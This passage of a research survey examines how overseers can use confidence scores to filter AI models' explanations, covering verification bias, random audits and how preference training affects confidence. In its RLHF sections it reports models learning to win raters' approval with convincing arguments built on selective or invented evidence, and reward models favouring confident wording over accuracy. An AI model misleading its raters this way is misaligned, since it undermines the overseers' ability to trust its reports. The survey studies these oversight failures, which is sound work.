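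Those correlations compare stages of training, and any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, so they aren't evidence that a better-scoring description is less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The correlations don't show whether the better-reconstructing descriptions from one finished autoencoder contain fewer false claims, which is what matters for using the score as a confidence. And a claim that the passage doesn't support may still be true of the model. When a prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, the description from the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which the model was apparently planning to use as a rhyme. Editing the description to refer to a mouse, and pushing the activations in the corresponding direction, changed the rhyme about half the time.

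Repetition appears to predict a description's accuracy better than reconstruction does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. This is a form of agreement confidence, with the advantage that each description comes from a different activation. But they could test it only on claims about the text. For claims about what the model believes, they compared conditions instead. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the prompts were more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the same pattern would appear if the activations only registered how artificial a prompt looked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also do not treat these rates as calibrated. If 20% of transcripts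 count as "aware", that doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

Denamganaï directly tested whether a reader can use the descriptions to tell true claims from false ones. The reader, a language model, had to rank a true account of a conversation above false accounts that differed from it in one or two claims. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches a reader given shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking. The reader scored 92–100% with the conversation itself. With the autoencoder's description, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, even though the descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation they came from. With an activation oracle's answer, it scored 19%, but the oracle was given only a general request, and a more specific question might have led to a higher score.

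Denamganaï's last test used the planted hint again. The two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without the hint, writing no reasoning, and comparing the answers showed when the hint had decided them. A simple linear classifier trained on the activations could detect this, so the cause of the answer was present in them. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of its influence from them or from the oracle's answers. A description could reconstruct the activations well while leaving out the hint's influence.

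## What happens when only confident explanations are acted on

An overseer who receives thousands of explanations can check only a few, so the natural shortcut is to set a confidence threshold, act on the explanations above it, and discard the rest or send them to a human reviewer. The threshold affects how many and what kinds of errors get through. It also limits what the overseer can later learn about the confidence scores.

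### Coverage and selective accuracy

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses two quantities to describe systems that act only when confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that pass the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Selective accuracy is 1 minus selective risk. The paper is about image classifiers that can answer "don't know", but the definitions work equally well for explanations.

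Let $p$ be the share of all explanations that are accurate. Let $a$ be the probability that an accurate explanation gets HIGH confidence, and $b$ the probability that an inaccurate one does. If the overseer keeps only the HIGH explanations, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{coverage}=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad \text{selective accuracy}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

The ratio of accurate to inaccurate explanations among those kept is

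$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The threshold therefore multiplies the odds that an explanation is accurate by $a/b$. A model that often outputs HIGH can still be useful if it does this much more often for accurate explanations than for inaccurate ones.

The table compares two scorers on 1,000 explanations, of which 700 are accurate.

| | Weak scorer ($a$ = 95%, $b$ = 90%) | Better scorer ($a$ = 80%, $b$ = 25%) |
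| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate explanations kept | 665 | 560 |
| Inaccurate explanations kept | 270 | 75 |
| Coverage | 93.5% | 63.5% |
| Selective accuracy | 71% | 88% |
| Accurate explanations lost | 35 | 140 |

The weak scorer resembles the chat models and activation oracles that report high confidence almost every time. Its threshold raises accuracy by only one point. The better scorer removes three quarters of the errors but also discards 140 accurate explanations. The remaining 75 errors are all labeled HIGH, so the overseer will act on them.

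For a score with only two levels, AUROC is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$, which is 0.525 for the weak scorer and 0.775 for the better one. The better scorer therefore separates right from wrong about as well as current models' confidence does on factual questions.

### When thresholds work

Thresholds save a lot of review work when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) ranked recent models' answers by an estimate of confidence. Dropping the least confident tenth raised accuracy in all 36 settings, by an average of 4.8 points. The most confident tenth of answers were 98% accurate and the least confident tenth 28%. The bottom fifth contained half of all the errors, so a reviewer who read only that fifth would find errors at two and a half times the rate of one who read at random. Thresholds can also work for explanations, as the filter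 on agreement did for activation oracles. When Torrielli and colleagues tested the oracles with forced-choice questions, the more confident half of the answers was right at least 90% of the time.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the usual practice of giving people the cases a model is unsure about. Their model at Google DeepMind fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and its confidence was measured by the agreement among up to 50 samples. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. Using the human verdict only for the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%.

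Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, so the improvement would probably be a little smaller on new ones. The model made about 236 errors, but only 111 were in the 280 sentences that people rated. The other 125 were above the threshold, so even perfect reviewers of the 280 could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Both studies used confidence in an answer to select answers. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that selecting explanations requires a score for the explanation itself. They trained simple classifiers and explained each prediction with importance scores for the input features. They counted an explanation as good if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and used a simulated expert to judge plausibility.

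One task was to tell from brain recordings whether a person was asleep. Confidence in the prediction had an AUROC of 0.24 for identifying good explanations, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. Keeping only the explanations of confident predictions would have been worse than discarding explanations at random. On two of the other datasets, confidence did slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.62.

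Stradiotti and colleagues also trained a filter on labelled explanations, and the filter scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on the five datasets. Part of its advantage comes from receiving measurements of faithfulness and stability that were also used to define a good explanation. This overlap doesn't affect the result for prediction confidence. That result is clear evidence against using confidence in an answer to filter explanations, although it comes from small classifiers rather than language models.

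### High scores fall on a retest

Explanations that pass a threshold on a noisy score do so partly through luck, so their average score will fall on a retest.

To see by how much, write an observed score as $X=T+E$, where $T$ is the true score (the average over endless retests) and $E$ is random error unrelated to $T$. The best straight-line prediction of $T$ from $X$ has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\rho$$

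The first step holds because $E$ is unrelated to $T$ and so adds nothing to the covariance. The result, $\rho$, is the score's reliability, which the ICC measures. With a mean score of $\mu$,

$$\text{expected true score}=\mu+\rho\,(X-\mu)$$

Consider a feature label with a detection score of 0.90, where the mean is 0.67 and the reliability 0.18. These values are close to what van der Ben and colleagues found for Pythia when they redrew the examples. The expected true score is

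$$0.67+0.18\times(0.90-0.67)\approx 0.71$$

A label that looked 0.23 better than average is probably only 0.04 better. These numbers are illustrative, not results from the experiments, and a straight line may fit poorly near the top of the scale.

If 0.90 were instead the average of 14 independent draws, which would give a reliability of about 0.75, the expected true score would be about 0.84. A remedy that needs less testing is to select labels with one set of examples and report their scores on another, since only the labels that pass the first test need the second. This doesn't improve the selection, but it gives an unbiased estimate of the selected labels' scores.

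Agreement confidence has the same weakness when there are few samples. An explanation that a model would repeat 80% of the time has an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of appearing in ten out of ten samples, which would give it a confidence of 100%.

### The errors that remain

Retesting corrects for errors that got high confidence by chance, but not for errors that get high confidence every time. Raising the confidence threshold removes the lower-confidence errors first, so the consistently confident ones make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

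In the example with the better scorer, 75 of the 300 inaccurate explanations pass the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 300 leave out the same influence, such as the candidates' gender in the nurse question, and always get HIGH confidence. Then only 15 of the other 240 pass. These systematic errors make up 20% of all inaccurate explanations but 80% of those that pass.

Raising the threshold can then lower accuracy. If a stricter threshold keeps 280 accurate explanations, all 60 systematic errors and 2 of the other errors, selective accuracy falls from 88% to 82%, and the overseer also loses half of the accurate explanations.

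Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are in models' answers to trivia and science questions. They drew 15 more samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if every sample gave the same wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Checking whether samples agree therefore missed a larger share of the larger models' errors.

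Agreement detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the self-consistent ones with 0.36 to 0.54. This difference follows largely from the definition, since Tan and colleagues picked the self-consistent errors for perfect agreement, and such errors can hardly look less certain than right answers. A more informative result is that token probabilities also did worse on self-consistent errors (0.46 to 0.63) than on the others (0.65 to 0.86). Changing the measure of confidence therefore solves only part of the problem.

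*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) suggests that a second round of filtering achieves little. Two small models, Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, were right on 74.6% and 73.8% of the answers in which they had at least 0.95 confidence. Dropping the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy to 77.7% and 79.3%. A perfect ranking would have raised both figures to more than 92%.

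A second model can help detect wrong answers, because models tend to make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues added a second model's activations to a trained error detector, which raised its AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on trivia questions. This method is less promising for explanations, because a second model may well be able to identify a film's director but has no special access to why the first model gave its answer.

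### What the overseer no longer sees

An overseer learns whether an explanation is accurate only if someone checks it, and the confidence threshold often determines which ones people check. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above some level, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

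Lakkaraju and colleagues described the same difficulty for algorithms in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge grants bail. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a prediction that works well for them may fail for those whom judges detain. D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the problem affects current attempts to evaluate AI, because the data come from the decision system the AI is meant to improve.

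Suppose the overseer in the example checks all 635 HIGH explanations and none of the LOW ones. The checks correctly measure 88% accuracy among the HIGH ones, but the accuracy of the other 365 remains unknown. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the range of possible overall accuracy in such cases, by counting every unchecked item first as wrong and then as right. Here, the accuracy of all 1,000 explanations could be anything from 56% to 92.5%.

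Checking only the LOW explanations is more dangerous, because the overseer then acts on the explanations that nobody checks. Reviewers would find 225 errors among the 365 LOW explanations, but any number of the other 635 could be wrong. This arrangement is common. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that sends some questions to human experts and has to learn how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence. The system gets feedback only on the questions it sends, and only after the experts have worked through their queue.

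A mixed policy can also mislead, though less obviously. The table shows the results when the overseer checks every HIGH explanation and a random fifth of the LOW ones, then counts only the checked cases.

| | All explanations: HIGH / LOW | Share with HIGH | Checked explanations: HIGH / LOW | Share with HIGH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 560 / 140 | 80% | 560 / 28 | 95% |
| Inaccurate | 75 / 225 | 25% | 75 / 45 | 62.5% |

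Among the checked cases, HIGH confidence seems much less informative than it is, and the AUROC falls from 0.775 to 0.66. The overseer might conclude that the threshold is not worth using. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same pattern in medicine, where leaving out unverified patients makes a test look better at detecting disease and worse at ruling it out. Researchers often miss this problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

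With finer scores, the link between confidence and accuracy looks weaker among the kept explanations, even if someone checks all of them. For example, if 1,000 explanations have perfectly calibrated scores, with 200 each at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the AUROC is 0.69 across all of them but only 0.60 among those at 80% or 90%. The scores are still calibrated, and the AUROC falls only because they cover a narrower range, as they did for the feature labels that Huang and colleagues tested.

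### Better on average, worse for some

A confidence threshold can raise accuracy overall while lowering it for some groups of cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this in classifiers that rely on misleading clues. In one of the paper's five datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It will then fail on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

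In a dataset about hair colour in photographs, where the misleading clue was gender, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose. In a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy improved for every group, but unequally. When the threshold was set to keep half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold of $\tau$ keeps the right answers with margins above $\tau$ and the wrong ones with margins below $-\tau$:

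$$\text{selective accuracy}=\frac{P(M\ge\tau)}{P(M\ge\tau)+P(M\le-\tau)}$$

Suppose one group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is 69% without a threshold and 82% with a threshold of 1. For a group with a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, the threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. The threshold removes answers with margins near zero, and the confident answers that remain are mostly correct in the first group but mostly wrong in the second.

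The better scorer's results could hide such a group. In the table, 100 of the 1,000 explanations are for decisions where a patient's ethnicity influenced the model, and most of those 100 don't mention that influence.

| Group | Explanations | Accurate | Kept | Accurate among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnicity had no influence | 900 | 73% | 590 | 93% |
| Ethnicity had an influence | 100 | 40% | 45 | 22% |
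| All | 1,000 | 70% | 635 | 88% |

The overseer sees only the last row, where the threshold looks like a success. A threshold can also select explanations by group instead of by quality, as it would by language in Resck and colleagues' results.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues used group labels to train classifiers that were about equally accurate in each group, and thresholds then improved accuracy in every group. To do the same for explanations, developers would have to know the groups in advance. They could group explanations by language or subject, but an influence that no explanation mentions is much harder to label.

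### Random audits on both sides of the threshold

The most direct remedy for verification bias is to check some explanations at random, both above and below the threshold. The chance of a check can differ between the two sides, as long as the overseer knows it and corrects for it. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that someone checks explanation $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 when the explanation is wrong and 0 when it is right, the estimated number of errors is

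$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Each explanation that had a one-in-five chance of being checked counts as five. Under the mixed policy above, the 45 errors found among the LOW explanations become 225 and the 28 accurate ones become 140, which restores the true shares of 80% and 25%.

Spot-checking a small share of the HIGH explanations gives a noisy estimate of how many are wrong. If the overseer checks 5% of the 635, or about 32, the checks will typically find around four errors. Each counts as 20, and the estimate of 75 errors has a standard error of about 38. Checking 20% reduces the standard error to about 17. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* found in simulations that a standard correction for medical tests is inadequate when there are few false negatives, probably for the same reason, since a few verified cases must then represent all the unverified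 ones.

Reweighting is impossible if some explanations have no chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps by treating experts' decisions as correct where the experts are consistent. This would be risky for explanations, because reviewers may consistently accept wrong ones that are plausible, and these systematic errors would then enter the data as accurate explanations.

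Choi and colleagues studied how to divide a limited number of checks among outputs with different levels of confidence. Their method uses confidence only to sort the outputs into groups, so it doesn't require calibrated scores. They check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size to get an overall estimate. They tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to several thousand exam questions, 80.5% of which were right. With 200 checks, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when larger groups got proportionally more.

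Simple random sampling, which ignores confidence, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Sorting by confidence therefore helps a little, but an even split between confidence levels can be worse than not sorting at all, because it uses many of the checks on confidence levels that the model rarely reports.

Language models could do some of the checking, but people still have to measure how often these judges are wrong. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels this takes and found that using a judge would have saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a tested model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could agree with most of them and still be poor at spotting the wrong ones.

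### Thresholds with guarantees

Some methods choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs labelled examples, which it uses to calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a series of thresholds, and it searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it kept almost 60% of the images and guaranteed with 99.9% probability that a classifier's top five guesses included the right label for at least 98% of those it kept.

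Recent work applies similar methods to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) limits the error rate among the answers a model gives, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does the same for the verdicts of a model that grades another model's answers.

These guarantees don't require calibrated confidence. If the confidence score is poor, the threshold just keeps very few explanations. They do assume that the labelled examples and the later cases are independent draws from the same source. This is a serious obstacle for explanations, because researchers mostly have reliable labels for planted hints and secrets, while an overseer wants to apply the threshold to ordinary questions. Recalibrating an activation oracle lost much of its benefit even when only the set of secret words changed. The guarantees also cover only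 the average over all cases, so they would not have protected the group in which ethnicity had an influence.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Its simplest method audits every decision below the threshold and each decision above it with a small probability $\gamma$. The method moves the threshold after each error an auditor finds. The aim is for at most a share $\alpha$ of all errors to go undetected.

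With $\alpha$ at 10%, spot checks at 5% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, an error found above the threshold raises it by 0.17. An error found below lowers it by 0.001. The first step is so much larger partly because each spot-checked error stands for 20. In the long run the steps balance only if about one error in ten escapes. After $n$ errors, the expected share that has escaped differs from $\alpha$ by at most

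$$\frac{1/\eta+1/\gamma}{n}$$

With these settings the limit is $120/n$, where $n$ is the number of errors. After 3,000 errors, the share is within 4 percentage points of the target, but after 100 errors the formula guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when errors are rare, and offer a variant that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions instead. That limit tightens as the number of decisions grows, even if few of them are wrong.

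The guaranteed limit on the share of errors that escape auditing holds even if the confidence scores are useless, but the overseer has to audit more decisions when the scores are bad. With useless scores, letting no more than 10% of errors escape would mean auditing about 90% of decisions. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labelling, the share of escaped errors mostly stayed close to the target.

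An overseer who wants a quick check of a fixed threshold can use a much simpler bound. Suppose someone draws $n$ of the kept explanations at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $r$, this would happen with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result:

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

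If 100 random checks find no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, and if 300 find none, that it is below 1%. Ten such checks are weak evidence, because with the better scorer, where 12% of the kept explanations are wrong, ten random checks would find no errors 28% of the time. The bound applies only to the population sampled, so an overseer who wants a limit of 1% in each of ten groups needs 300 error-free checks in each group.

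All of these methods depend on checks that reveal the truth, and Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right. In practice, auditors sometimes accept wrong explanations and reject correct ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found, in a study of 4,551 judgments, that elaborate accounts of how a piece of work was done led some language models to reject correct work. Even a very capable judge cannot certify confidence scores without any true labels. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, such a judge's estimate of a model's calibration error is wrong by at least 0.5. A judge that knows the subject will usually do better, but nobody can confirm that it has done so without labels.

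If a checker notices an inaccurate explanation with probability $s$, the simple bound rises to about $3/(sn)$, so a checker who notices half of the errors needs twice as many clean checks to reach the same bound. When an explanation leaves out the candidates' gender, someone who only reads it may have an $s$ close to zero, and no number of clean readings would then give a useful bound.

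## How readers and training respond to confident explanations

A confidence threshold is useful only while confidence predicts accuracy, and that relationship can change once people act on it. Readers may trust a confident tone that has nothing to do with accuracy. Developers then train models on readers' judgements, which can reward models for sounding confident whether or not their explanations are accurate.

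### What readers take from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants didn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

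Each cell in the table gives ECE and then AUROC, for the model's own confidence and for the participants' estimates.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers of default explanations | Readers of matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

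With default explanations, people were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they usually overestimated the models. Part of the overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked evenly across levels of model confidence, so GPT-4o mini was right on only 63% of the questions, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone used to its normal accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, because a wide spread of confidence should make that easier.

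Other participants saw answers in nine styles, in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted the answer more when the model sounded surer or the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

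The last column of the table shows simulated results for wording that matches the model's own confidence. Participants saw a balanced mix of styles, and Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the estimates where the style matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, which is worse than with the chosen cut-offs but still better than with default explanations.

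Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't find a better one. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

The matched wording also reduces faithfulness. To get a hedged explanation, the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure. In one question, a moving cart hits another and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. The hedge may accurately reflect the model's confidence, but the model gave a reason for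 it because the prompt asked for one.

### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested whether a more persuasive style of explanation changes people's decisions. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each of 20 decisions, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned whether they had been right.

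Explanations of any style did not significantly affect people's accuracy (p = 0.44). Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy, but found no evidence of this. This result concerns people's confidence in their own decisions, and the immediate feedback they received, which readers of explanations seldom get, may have restrained that confidence.

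People followed the model more often when it explained itself, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral explanations. Extreme persuasion seemed to put some people off. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed wrong predictions more often, and in some conditions this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. This would explain why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy.

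The two studies are compatible. The tone of GPT-4o's explanations depended on the prompt and not on how likely the prediction was to be right, so participants couldn't use it to judge how much to trust a prediction. However, participants in both studies were judging answers or predictions, and neither study tested whether readers can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

### How training on approval could raise confidence

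Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which response people will choose. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Training on human ratings may make a model sound more confident in explanations whose accuracy nobody can check. If raters mark down doubt, training will remove it. Raters also mark down errors, but only the ones they notice, and they will notice few in a model's account of its own reasons.

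Suppose an explanation is accurate with probability $p$, and a rater notices an inaccurate one with probability $s$. Confident wording earns 1 point if the rater notices no error and costs 4 points if they do. The expected gain from sounding confident is

$$\bigl[1-s(1-p)\bigr]-4s(1-p)=1-5s(1-p)$$

If raters notice 90% of errors, confidence raises the expected score only when the explanation has at least a 78% chance of being accurate. If they notice 10%, confidence always raises it, even when the explanation is certainly wrong. The point values are invented, but any bonus for confidence will reward confident wrong explanations if raters notice a small enough share of errors.

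*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters disliked expressions of uncertainty but did not prefer emphatic ones. Phrases that strengthen a claim were slightly more common in the responses raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Reward models favour high confidence scores as well as confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to existing responses. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher score above the other, whether the response was good or bad.

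The effect on the trained models is less uniform. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B show a lower ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy improved. The harm was clearer when some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model graded the whole response. When Llama3-8B then answered without reasoning first, its stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets. On science questions, the AUROC had been 0.61 before preference training. The effect was smaller for Mistral-7B.

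In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models how confident they were in each option of multiple-choice questions, before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between the stated percentages and actual accuracy, was higher after training for all six models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.17 to 0.41.

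The trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. The average difference was 18 percentage points when models stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high". Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining. This might also work when a model rates its own explanation, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only answers.

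Approval can't be the only cause of overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* followed one Llama model as it was trained on example responses, then on preferences, and finally on rewards for correct answers. The model's probabilities became more concentrated at every stage, including the last, which didn't involve anyone's approval. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data. Training on examples gave well-calibrated confidence, with an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while reinforcement learning and preference training left the model's probabilities too extreme.

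Training can also change when confidence is informative. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after training on examples, confidence was most useful partway through a chain of thought, for deciding when to stop. After reinforcement learning, it was most useful for comparing finished chains. An overseer who sets a confidence threshold for one version of a model should therefore retest it on the next version.

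### Approved but not accurate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that training can win approval without improving accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Raters had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points after the model was trained, depending on the reward model, but the answers were barely more accurate.

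The model's arguments became more convincing after training. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward model, the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 70%. Raters were often sure of these mistaken judgements. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers used selective or invented evidence. In a programming task, the share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

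The raters worked under time pressure and the models were small, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems. The reward also concerned whether the answer was correct, which a reader with enough time could have checked against the passage. Readers have no such text for checking whether an explanation is faithful.

No study appears to have shown that training raises a model's confidence most where raters can't check accuracy, or that training raises confidence in explanations as it does in answers, so these two parts of the argument are still inference. Wen and colleagues measured the raters' confidence, not the model's.

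However, in an early test on successive versions of Olmo 3, Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations become more informative during post-training. The reasoning training that Gani and colleagues studied also made some models sound less certain. Researchers would have to measure confidence and accuracy at each stage of training to find out whether explanations and confidence both improve or confidence rises faster than accuracy.

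Preference training does not have to make a model overconfident. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to score good responses higher when they expressed confidence and bad responses higher when they expressed doubt. Preference training with this reward model cut Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.027 when it answered science questions directly.

### Rewarding honest confidence

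A reward can make honesty the best policy if it uses a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a stated confidence that equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. If the true chance is $p$ and the model states $q$, the squared penalty is $(1-q)^2$ when it is right and $q^2$ when it is wrong. The expected penalty is

$$\begin{aligned}
&p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\\
&\quad=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)
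\end{aligned}$$

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number, so the penalty is smallest when $q=p$.

Some scoring rules that look sensible reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose the penalty is the absolute gap between stated confidence and outcome, and the true chance of being correct is 60%. Stating 60% then gives an average penalty of 0.48, while stating 100% gives only 0.40. The Brier score squares the gap, which changes the average penalties to 0.24 and 0.40, so stating the true chance scores better.

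Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to ordinary reasoning training. Their model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. One might worry that it would give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, since these carry no penalty. But a model that states its true chance of being right expects to earn

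$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which always increases with $p$, so the best strategy is still to give the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, lacks this protection because its penalties have no upper limit. With that rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

The method worked well on answers. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With ordinary training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the Brier term improved these to 0.03 and 0.69 and barely changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On six datasets the model had not trained on, the term reduced the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement but still far from the 0.03 it achieved on familiar questions.

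Later work has refined the approach. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards by giving up accuracy, mainly on harder questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five training methods and improved them all by first training the model on examples of calibrated confidence. It judged each method by how well the model's confidence matched the correctness of its answers.

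### The missing labels

A scoring rule trains a model's confidence about whatever the labels measure. If the labels measure whether the answer was right, the best $q$ is the chance that the *answer* is right, however the question is worded. For example, when Afolabi and colleagues' medical questions include the correct hint, perfect training on answer labels would teach ChatGPT-5 to state nearly 100% confidence every time, even though its explanations almost never mention the hint.

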